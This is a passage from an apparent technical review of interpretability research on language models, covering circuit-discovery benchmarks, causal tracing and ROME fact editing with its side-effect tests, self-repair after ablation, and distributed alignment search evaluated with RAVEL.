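| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

The "inputs" version of EAP-IG moves the prompt's embeddings step by step towards those of the other prompt. It performed best on average across tasks. The "activations" version does this separately for each layer's activations, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers. Methods that select whole components did poorly, partly because including a component also includes all of its outgoing edges.

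On GPT-2 small, where researchers have studied indirect object identification most, the edge methods are almost tied, so a good result there is weak evidence for a new method. Surprisingly, exact patching of each edge came far behind on Qwen-2.5 and scored below random on the known circuit, even though it computes the quantity that attribution patching only estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow. They also point out that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together.

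### What a full graph would need

The second explanation applies to every method that scores edges or components one at a time. For two components i and j that a researcher patches together, the expansion that Zhang and Wang use gives, to second order,

joint effect ≈ effect of i + effect of j + δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

The last term is the interaction between the components. Zhang and Wang's correction covers the curvature within each component but leaves out these cross terms. By their count, the number of Hessian-vector products needed to measure them all grows with the square of the number of components. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and its 32,491 edges form about 528 million. Groups of three or more add further terms that pairwise scores don't include.

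How much this matters depends on the behaviour. For gender bias, the separate effects of the heads came within about 11% of their joint effect. In the indirect object circuit, the backup heads do little until the name movers are removed, so testing the backup heads alone misses their importance. The learned mask in the benchmark adjusts many edges at once but was not the best method overall, so searching jointly does not guarantee a better circuit.

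A full graph would also have to specify the prompts used to make it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts like "The organization estimates that 40-", which it usually continues with another number. Adding noise to the number, as in causal tracing, and passing the result through head 5.6 lowered the probability of a numerical continuation from 88.1% to 82.5%. Patching the head from a prompt with a different number left that probability at 88.0%. They suggest that the head helps the model recognise that the token is a number, and that only the noise disrupts this. The head would therefore belong only in a graph based on the noise experiment.

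## Edited facts and the first tests for side effects, from 2022

The noise experiment on head 5.6 used causal tracing, a method from research on factual recall. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 XL stores a fact. They then rewrote facts at that location and built a dataset to check whether the edits had disturbed other facts.

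### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of denoising in which random noise corrupts the subject of the prompt. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", Meng and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" whose standard deviation was three times that of ordinary embeddings. They then restored one hidden state at a time (the residual stream at one token after one layer). The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is that state's indirect effect.

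Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the states at the end of the prompt in the last layers recovered much of this loss, as expected so close to the output. Meng and colleagues also found a strong effect much earlier, at the last token of the subject. Restoring the state there after layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss.

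To separate the effects of MLP and attention blocks, they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single block had almost no effect. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs regained up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs regained only 1.6. They then restored a hidden state while holding the MLPs at that token at their noisy values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs, so the lowest states had been acting through the MLPs above them.

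Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. Some facts depart from the average pattern. For example, when the model recalls where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, "Mitsubishi" is the decisive token and "Electric" hardly matters.

### Writing a new fact into the weights

To test this account, Meng and colleagues developed rank-one model editing, or ROME, which changes one matrix in one MLP. The matrix W turns a vector of neuron activations k, called the key, into the MLP's output v, called the value. An edit has three steps:

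1. Run the model on short texts that end with the subject, and average the neuron activations at its last token. This gives the key k\*.
2. Search for an output v\* that makes the model predict the new answer, with a penalty for changing what it predicts after "[subject] is a".
3. Replace W with

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C records how keys vary and overlap in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. The update is called "rank-one" because the added term is one column times one row. Of the matrices that turn k\* into v\*, W′ changes the outputs for other keys the least, in the least-squares sense.

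The formula also shows how far an edit spreads. For any other key k, the MLP's output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) · s, where s = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*

A subject whose key gives s = 0.2 receives a fifth of the change meant for the edited subject. The edited subject receives nearly all of the change in any sentence, because k\* identifies the subject and not the question about it, so the edit can also alter other facts about that subject. For example, after an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

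### Neighbouring facts as a test of specificity

The dataset, CounterFact, contains 21,919 false statements to write into a model, each with prompts for testing the result. One record moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow:

| Test | Example prompt | The model passes if it prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Success | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" | Glasgow to Ankara |
| Paraphrase | "Gazi University is headquartered in" | Glasgow to Ankara |
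| Neighbourhood | "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in" | Ankara to Glasgow |

The record has ten neighbourhood prompts, all about other organisations based in Ankara. If the edited model gives Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara on three of them, its neighbourhood score is 70%. Meng and colleagues chose similar subjects because an edit is most likely to spread to them. On an older test, which used one unrelated fact per edit, ordinary fine-tuning (further training) of a single layer lowered the score only from 24.2% to 23.2%. On CounterFact, the same method nearly halved the neighbourhood score.

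| GPT-2 XL | Success | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME's 75.4% should be compared with the unedited model's 78.1%, since that model already gets about a fifth of the prompts wrong. But the test compares only two answers, so a model that now places the Turkish Historical Society in Paris still passes if it ranks Ankara above Glasgow.

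The neighbourhood prompts also never mention the edited subject, so they avoid the key that triggers the edit most strongly. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) give an example in which ROME has edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome. Once the text mentions the Louvre, the edited model also completes "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Their harder test, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt.

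On GPT-2 XL, ROME's neighbourhood score fell from 0.76 to 0.14 when the sentence was added. The unedited model's score also fell, from 0.78 to 0.52, so the added sentence causes errors even without an edit. But the gap between the two models grew from 0.02 to 0.38. Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes scored lower than ROME on the original test but higher on the harder one, at 0.38. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured KL divergence from the unedited model. For ROME, it was 22 times as large with the added sentence as without it.

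### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits as support for causal tracing, because edits worked best on average near the layers that tracing had identified. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether this pattern held for individual facts. They compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

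At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those two percentages overstate the case somewhat, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success. They also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as changing the weights so that the model gives the right answer despite noise added to the subject. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

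They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream, so a layer can be a good place to change a fact even if it contributes little to recalling it. The low correlation doesn't refute causal tracing's measurements of what the stored activations contribute in a particular run, but it undermines using a successful edit to confirm that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

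Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about attention heads. An earlier method had selected 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B as the location of truthfulness. Adding a simple steering vector at those heads made answers more truthful, while adding one at random heads often had no noticeable effect, which looks like good evidence for the selection. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the intervention separately for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well. For five of 24 randomly chosen heads, intervening on that head alone worked as well as fine-tuning across all layers.

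Tracing results can also depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a test in which tracing located the Eiffel Tower's city at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt expressed the fact. This is some evidence against the idea that a single layer stores the fact, though the model may retrieve it by different routes.

More precise localisation may still help editing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) reports that edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching mostly change components that extract an answer from the residual stream, and leave more of the components that look up the fact intact. It argues that this makes the edits less robust. If so, tracing can find components that matter for the answer and still lead to edits at the wrong stage of recall.

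### Required consequences and side effects

A good edit should change some other facts. If Lionel Messi moves to Inter Miami, his league changes too, but his date of birth does not. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use "ripple effects" for the further changes that an edit implies. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests for these changes and also for facts that should stay the same. They illustrate it with an edit that gives the singer Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

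| Test | Correct result after the edit | Should the model's answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe has Prince as a sibling | Yes |
| Composition with the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | Yes |
| Composition through another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include Carminowe | Yes |
| Subject alias | Prince Roger Nelson also has this sibling | Yes |
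| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | No |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same | No |

The first four rows are required consequences, which follow from the edit together with facts that remain true. A change to either of the last two would be a side effect. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) calls required consequences positive ripple effects and side effects negative ripple effects. Researchers can't use a causal graph of the network to distinguish them, because the same components may carry both, so they have to decide in advance what the edit implies. They can't rely on KL divergence either. If the model's answer about Messi's league stays exactly the same, the divergence on that prompt is zero, even though the edit has failed there.

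Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Methods that change weights averaged between 38% and 66% across the tests. Logical generalisation was especially hard for popular subjects, which have more facts connected to them. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% on randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% on popular ones.

They also examined 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models. The models repeated their old answers in only 20.5% to 27% of these cases. In the others, they produced a wrong or unrelated answer, or a statement that the answer was unknown. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", gave better average results than changing the weights. The benchmark covers only facts within two steps of the edit, so it wouldn't detect whether editing France's capital had also changed a model's answer about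 Poland's population.

### Edited models in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods are better at protecting related facts that should stay the same than at updating those that should change. AlphaEdit, introduced in 2024, limits weight changes to directions meant to leave existing knowledge intact. *SUIT* (2025) reports RippleEdits results for 100 edits to popular subjects. AlphaEdit scored 100% on preservation and 60% on relation specificity, but 21% on logical generalisation. MEMIT, which extends ROME by spreading the change over several layers, scored 7%, 22% and 19% on the same measures.

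Success scores may overstate how reliably an edit changes even the fact it targets. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes tests with negated questions, for which the new answer would be wrong. Edited models still tended to give that answer, which suggests that the edit had linked the subject to a word largely regardless of what the question meant.

The damage is greater when edits accumulate. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied a sequence of edits to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Before editing, the model scored 15.5% on unrelated questions. ROME reduced the score to zero and AlphaEdit reduced it to 8%, although AlphaEdit left mathematical reasoning close to its original level after 100 edits. A method that stores new facts outside the model and adds the relevant ones to the prompt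 kept the score at 15.5%.

Ren and colleagues attribute the damage to directions in which a layer's activations normally vary very little. They measure the relative change along direction k as

R = √n · |c| / σ

where c is the change that the edit causes along that direction, and σ/√n is the typical size of the activations there over n inputs. When σ is tiny, even a small edit can exceed the normal signal. Over a sequence of ROME edits, larger values of R went with worse scores on unrelated questions (ρ = −0.91). For AlphaEdit there was no such relation (ρ = 0.03), so this account does not explain its losses.

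Standard tests of edits can miss a collapse in a model's general ability. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 edits with each of five combinations of model and editing method. In three of them, the model's score fell to chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, while edit success stayed at 100% and results on neighbouring facts looked normal. One of the three was AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B.

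AlphaEdit's results may differ partly because of the model being edited. *Moir* (2026) found it stable on Llama 3 and OLMo 2. On Qwen3, however, the model's mathematics and coding scores fell to near zero when AlphaEdit used statistics from Wikipedia, the same kind that form C in ROME. With different statistics, the scores stayed near their original level.

Other recent methods reportedly cause much less damage. *EngramEdit* (2026), which edits only selected embeddings for short word sequences, kept over 96% of the model's average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits. With *FisherEdit* (2026), perplexity (how poorly a model predicts ordinary text) rose only from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000.

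Fine-tuning, which many developers use to update models, can also damage a model's knowledge of related facts. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught false facts to four recent Qwen and Gemma models, then retested connected facts that the models had known. More than a third of the models' answers became wrong, and errors appeared up to five links away from the false fact. Facts whose answers were widely referenced entities were damaged most. The count includes any answers that would have to change if the false fact were true, so not every error is a side effect.

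A model can also keep its test scores and lose an ability that the tests don't cover. Anand asked edited models about facts that no edit had touched and supplied a passage with a different answer. The measure was

M = log P(passage's answer) − log P(remembered answer)

A large positive or negative M means that the model strongly favours one source. After 1,000 edits by a cautious form of fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score was unchanged at 62.75%. But when the passage was false, M varied 36% less from fact to fact, and its size predicted less reliably whether the model had chosen the right source. Random weight changes of the same size had almost no such effect. When Anand gave the model a mixture of correct and misleading documents, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%.

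## Compensation and redundancy, from 2023

A component can be important even if ablating it barely changes the model's output, because later components often change their own output in response and offset part of the ablation's effect. This is called self-repair. The total effect then understates what the component contributes in the intact network, as it did in the worked example of a network with a backup component.

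### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact and measured the logit of the model's top-ranked token.

For the direct effect, they converted each layer's output directly into logits, keeping the final normalisation (which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size) at its original value. For the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its value on other prompts, 15 for each test, and let the rest of the model recompute. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, and outside the late layers the two were only weakly correlated. The total effect ought to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's output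 and may also disrupt later layers that use it.

McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time and recomputed the direct effect of every later layer. In their examples, attention layer 20 then raised the top token's logit much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

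The late MLP layers contributed differently. In the intact model, many of them lower the logit of the top token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. Ablating an attention layer that raised this logit made the MLPs lower it less. This reduced the measured drop in the logit, even though the MLPs did not take over the attention layer's function.

Total compensation is the sum of the changes in direct effect across all later layers. It was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that adds 1.0 to the answer's logit would make it appear to add only 0.3. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation, and almost all of the compensation came from MLPs erasing less. Attention layers contributed a larger share when the ablated layer was earlier in the network.

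### Repair of single heads

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated individual heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

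"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" measured self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one, for every attention head of Pythia-1B on 1 million tokens of The Pile, the model's training data. Many heads showed self-repair, especially in later layers, and the same was true in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama. The amount varied widely between tokens, from almost none to more than the head's direct effect, in which case the ablation improved the prediction. Researchers therefore can't recover a head's direct effect by multiplying its total effect by a fixed factor.

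Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no attention or MLP layer reads their output. The cause is the final normalisation. If S is the normalisation factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, then for such a head

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the stream. S′ is then smaller than S, and dividing by S′ instead of S amplifies everything that remains. If the original logit is 10, S/S′ is 1.02 and ΔDE is −0.5, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

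Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as a rough indication because, to get a usable average, they had to select the tokens with the largest direct effects and limit each token's share to between 0% and 100%.

They also traced erasure to individual neurons. In over 40% of the cases they examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But the neurons responsible change with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to erasure on more than 16% of tokens.

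### The backup heads, measured again

The best-known case of self-repair is in the indirect object circuit of GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found eight backup name movers by ablating the three name movers and looking for heads whose direct effect had become large. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well these heads compensate. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each separately.

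Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the total effect of removing each of the eight heads, with and without the name movers in place, and found that the heads do not all behave alike. Without the name movers, head 10.2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a backup, and head 11.2 went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 had about the same effect in both conditions, even though they copy names much as the name movers do. Wang and colleagues had selected heads by direct effect, which may explain part of the disagreement.

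Later components can also worsen the damage from an ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit, which help when it is intact, push the model towards the wrong name when it is missing.

Training can also change the amount of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that during fine-tuning on the indirect-object task, self-repair of name mover 9.9 grew steadily, then changed abruptly.

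### Causes that single interventions miss

Philosophers knew of this difficulty long before researchers began ablating networks. In David Lewis's 1973 theory, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has adopted this idea along with its known problems.

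One of these is overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by the test, neither rock was a cause. Ablating one neuron at a time would likewise miss the effect of two neurons that each push a later component close to its maximum.

In preemption, one cause produces an effect that a second would otherwise have produced, as when Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. Preemption is easier to detect than true overdetermination because a researcher can remove the cause they have found and look for what replaces it, whereas overdetermination offers no first finding to start from. Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated overdetermination in a large language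 model, where parallel contributions usually add up and each remains partly visible.

Dependence can also fail to carry along a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. Ducking depended on the boulder and survival depended on ducking, but survival did not depend on the boulder, since without it the hiker would have been safe anyway. A network behaves like this if

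B = A

Y = 1 − A + B

When A = 1, forcing B to zero lowers Y from 1 to 0. Setting A to zero also changes B, but Y stays at 1 because the direct effect of +1 and the indirect effect of −1 cancel.

An edge from A to B and another from B to the output therefore don't establish that A matters for the output. According to a condition Mueller cites, the inference is safe if B lies on every path from A to the output and A can set B to any of its possible values. Few heads or neurons satisfy this condition, because the residual stream carries information around them.

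Keeping only components that affect the output can leave out earlier features that influence those components. A published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M contained a feature for "the next item" but no features leading into it. Mueller searched again with that feature's activation as the target and found earlier features that detect single numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

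### Removing a signal and restoring it

Researchers can catch some of these missed causes by running activation patching in both directions. In the table, 1 means that a component carries the signal from the clean prompt, and 0 means that it carries the value from the corrupted prompt.

| State | A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only B has the signal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
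| Only A has the signal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the signal is noising, and restoring it is denoising. Each test on a single component ends in one of the two middle rows:

| Test | A AND B | A OR B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the signal from A | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| Restore the signal to A | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Remove it from both | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 2 → 0 |

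Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the pattern in the first two rows to sort a circuit's edges. They label edges AND if only removal finds them, OR if only restoration does, and additive if both do.

They checked the classification on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by cutting one or two edges into the same component. Cutting one AND edge did about as much damage as cutting two, while cutting one OR edge did little. With additive edges, the second cut added substantially to the damage. The OR edges almost always came from heads with the same function, as expected if they are redundant. The classification depends on giving both searches the same number of edges. If the removal search returns many more, the method mislabels some additive edges as AND.

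The two tests also give different results for well-studied heads, so a researcher who ran only one would have missed part of the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by each test. The four backup heads that resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by restoration, but between 15th and 128th by removal. The nine heads that detect the repeated name or support that detection ranked between 19th and 139th by restoration, but between 2nd and 26th by removal.

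Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but note that a backup usually restores less than the original contributed. The analogy fails for a backup that is inactive on both prompts, like B in the worked network at x = 1 and x = 0. Copying B's value from either run to the other changes nothing, so finding B requires removing A as well.

### Joint ablation and its cost

A joint ablation removes several components in the same run. For two components, the quantity of interest is

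interaction = drop from removing both − drop from removing A − drop from removing B

In the tables above, the interaction is +1 for the OR, −1 for the AND and 0 for the sum. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same signs in GPT-2 small. The interaction between head 10.2 and the name movers is +0.26, which suggests redundancy. The interaction is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that supplies it, which fits a chain in which every link is necessary.

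The number of joint ablations grows quickly with group size, and testing every group of three heads in GPT-2 small would take 487,344. Testing pairs is not always enough, because if any one of three components can produce the output, removing two has no effect. Running both patching directions only doubles the work of a search, but it can't replace joint ablation for inactive backups.

Gong and colleagues reduce the cost by starting from components that the researcher already knows. They ablate this known set S, then score every other head u by

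score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S intact

This requires 284 evaluations for the three name movers and the other 141 heads. The score includes interactions of every order between u and the removed set, without separating them.

The area under the ROC curve for finding the eight documented backup heads was 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, the area fell to 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed. The ranking's average precision, which gives more weight to the highest-ranked heads, was 0.557, so there are still false positives near the top.

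Evidence from other circuits is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their score with the repair each head carried in 12 further tests, covering four mechanisms. The rank agreement was positive in 11 of them, but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit for induction worked better than adding random heads. It also worked better than adding the model's own next induction heads, a harder comparison, in five of the eight.

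### Normal mechanism or artefact?

Self-repair is puzzling because users don't ablate heads, so the ability to compensate for a missing one seems to have no benefit. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, but DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favor networks that can compensate.

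Rushing and Nanda consider whether some apparent repair is an arithmetic artefact of ablation, which can produce off-distribution activations. Normalisation is the clearest example. Zero-ablating one Pythia-160M head reduced the normalisation factor on every token tested, while resample ablation reduced it on 91% of tokens.

Another proposal is that repair could be part of ordinary processing. Several heads may be able to do the same job, with the earliest one doing it and leaving a signal that it is done. This fits the backup name movers, which copy names on other kinds of text and also when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to be repaired, so the proposal can't cover every head.

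*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested whether compensation already exists before an ablation. Four open models (7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) were asked whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

Instead of deleting the core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues moved them gradually between their values on a true statement and on a matching false one. They label the position λ: it is +1 at the neuron's original value, 0 halfway and −1 at the value from the opposite statement. A component that reacts only to failure should stay flat until the signal becomes weak. One that always opposes the core should follow a straight line:

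E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the component's contribution to the correct verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the strength of the coupling. If γ is negative, the component works against the core, and weakening the core reduces this opposition.

Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three positions predicted the contributions at intermediate positions with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. One neuron in Gemma lowered the correct verdict by 2.1 in the intact model but raised it by 3.9 once the core's signal had moved far enough.

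This is good evidence that some compensation is part of the normal mechanism, because the relationship stays linear within the range of values that the core neurons take on ordinary statements. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, since exchanging one ordinary value for another doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream as an ablation does. The experiment covers only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion of components that oppose the core may differ elsewhere.

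Their scale also shows how an ablation can combine a normal response with an artificial one. Suppose a core neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. Setting it to zero corresponds to λ = −5 for the true statement, far beyond the value that would signal "false". For the false statement it corresponds to λ = +5, which strengthens the original signal instead of removing it. Beyond λ = −1 the measured responses level off instead of following the straight line, so the repair after a zero ablation may be a poor measure of how strong the same coupling is on ordinary text.

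## Does a learned direction carry the feature? The dispute from 2023

The experiments described so far mostly replaced whole heads, layers or neurons, but features seldom correspond to these components. A feature is more often a direction in activation space, spread over many neurons that also serve other features. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers began using an optimiser to find one that changes the output as their hypothesis predicts. Since 2023 they have disagreed about what a successful search proves. The learned direction may carry the feature in the unaltered network, or the optimiser may have found some other way to push the output towards the same answer.

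### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An interchange intervention is activation patching used to test an explicit hypothesis. The researcher writes down an algorithm the network might implement and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. They then give one variable the value it has on a second input, do the same to the matching part of the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network produce the same output. If the outputs agree under every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present this theory in *Causal Abstraction* as a foundation for finding algorithms that faithfully simplify a model's low-level details.

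Indirect object identification (IOI) is a simple example. Suppose the algorithm has one variable, which records whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening sentence, and it answers with the name in the other place. In the base prompt, "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the repeated name comes second, so the algorithm answers "Mary". The source prompt swaps the names in the opening sentence, so the repeated name comes first. Copying the variable from source to base makes the algorithm answer with the second name in the base prompt, "John". The network passes on this pair if patching the matching part also makes it answer "John", even though the correct answer to both prompts is "Mary".

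Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the patched network gives the same answer as the altered algorithm. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for all variables indicates that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and usually count only the top answer, so a patch that moves the logits halfway towards "John" scores zero.

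### How distributed alignment search works

Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It is activation patching in a learned set of coordinates, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it. For a single direction d of length 1, the patched state is

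h = h_base + (d · Δ) d, where Δ = h_source − h_base

The state takes the source's value along d and keeps its own value in every direction at right angles to d.

Training adjusts d and keeps the network's weights fixed. The label for each pair is the altered algorithm's answer, such as "John" above. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the patched network assigns to that label. If a feature needs several dimensions, the method learns several directions at right angles to one another. The researcher chooses how many in the original method, while a later version, Boundless DAS, also learns the number (*Interpretability at Scale* (2023)).

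The original experiments found perfect alignments for two relations, simple equality and lexical entailment (whether one word's meaning implies another's). But on closer inspection, the representation of entailment could be split into parts that encoded the identities of the individual words, so the perfect alignment had not established what the network represented in that case.

### Changing one attribute and no other

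The DAS loss rewards a changed answer but does not penalize the patch's other effects. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, therefore test each direction or group of directions twice. Suppose a researcher has found a candidate direction for a city's continent. They run Llama2-7B on "Paris is in the continent of" and patch the candidate with its value from "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". They then apply the same patch to "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French".

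The Cause score is the share of prompts on which the target attribute changes correctly. The Iso (isolation) score is the share on which the other attributes stay the same, and the final score is the average of the two. Cities have six attributes: country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. Huang and colleagues also trained a multi-task version of DAS, whose loss adds a penalty for changing the other five. The table gives results on cities not used in training.

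| Attribute patched | Method | Cause | Iso | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | DAS | 86.4% | 67.3% | 76.9% |
| Continent | Multi-task DAS | 69.2% | 92.1% | 80.7% |
| Country | DAS | 83.8% | 30.1% | 57.0% |
| Country | Multi-task DAS | 65.6% | 82.7% | 74.2% |

Ordinary DAS changes a city's country more reliably, but it usually changes other attributes too. A researcher who measured only Cause would therefore prefer the less specific method. Across all five entity types in the dataset, the average was 56.5% for DAS, 60.1% for multi-task DAS and 40.5% for whole-state patching. An intervention that did nothing would score about 50%, because it would leave every attribute unchanged, so even the best method scored only about 10 points higher than doing nothing.

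Some of the failures may be due to the model rather than the method. All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried had trouble separating country from language, and latitude from longitude. RAVEL also counts the logical consequences of a change against the intervention. For example, moving Paris to Japan should also move it to Asia, and the RippleEdits benchmark would require that change, but RAVEL penalizes it. This makes RAVEL suitable for testing whether the model stores the attributes separately, but poorly suited to testing whether an edit is sensible.

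### A direction made of two useless parts

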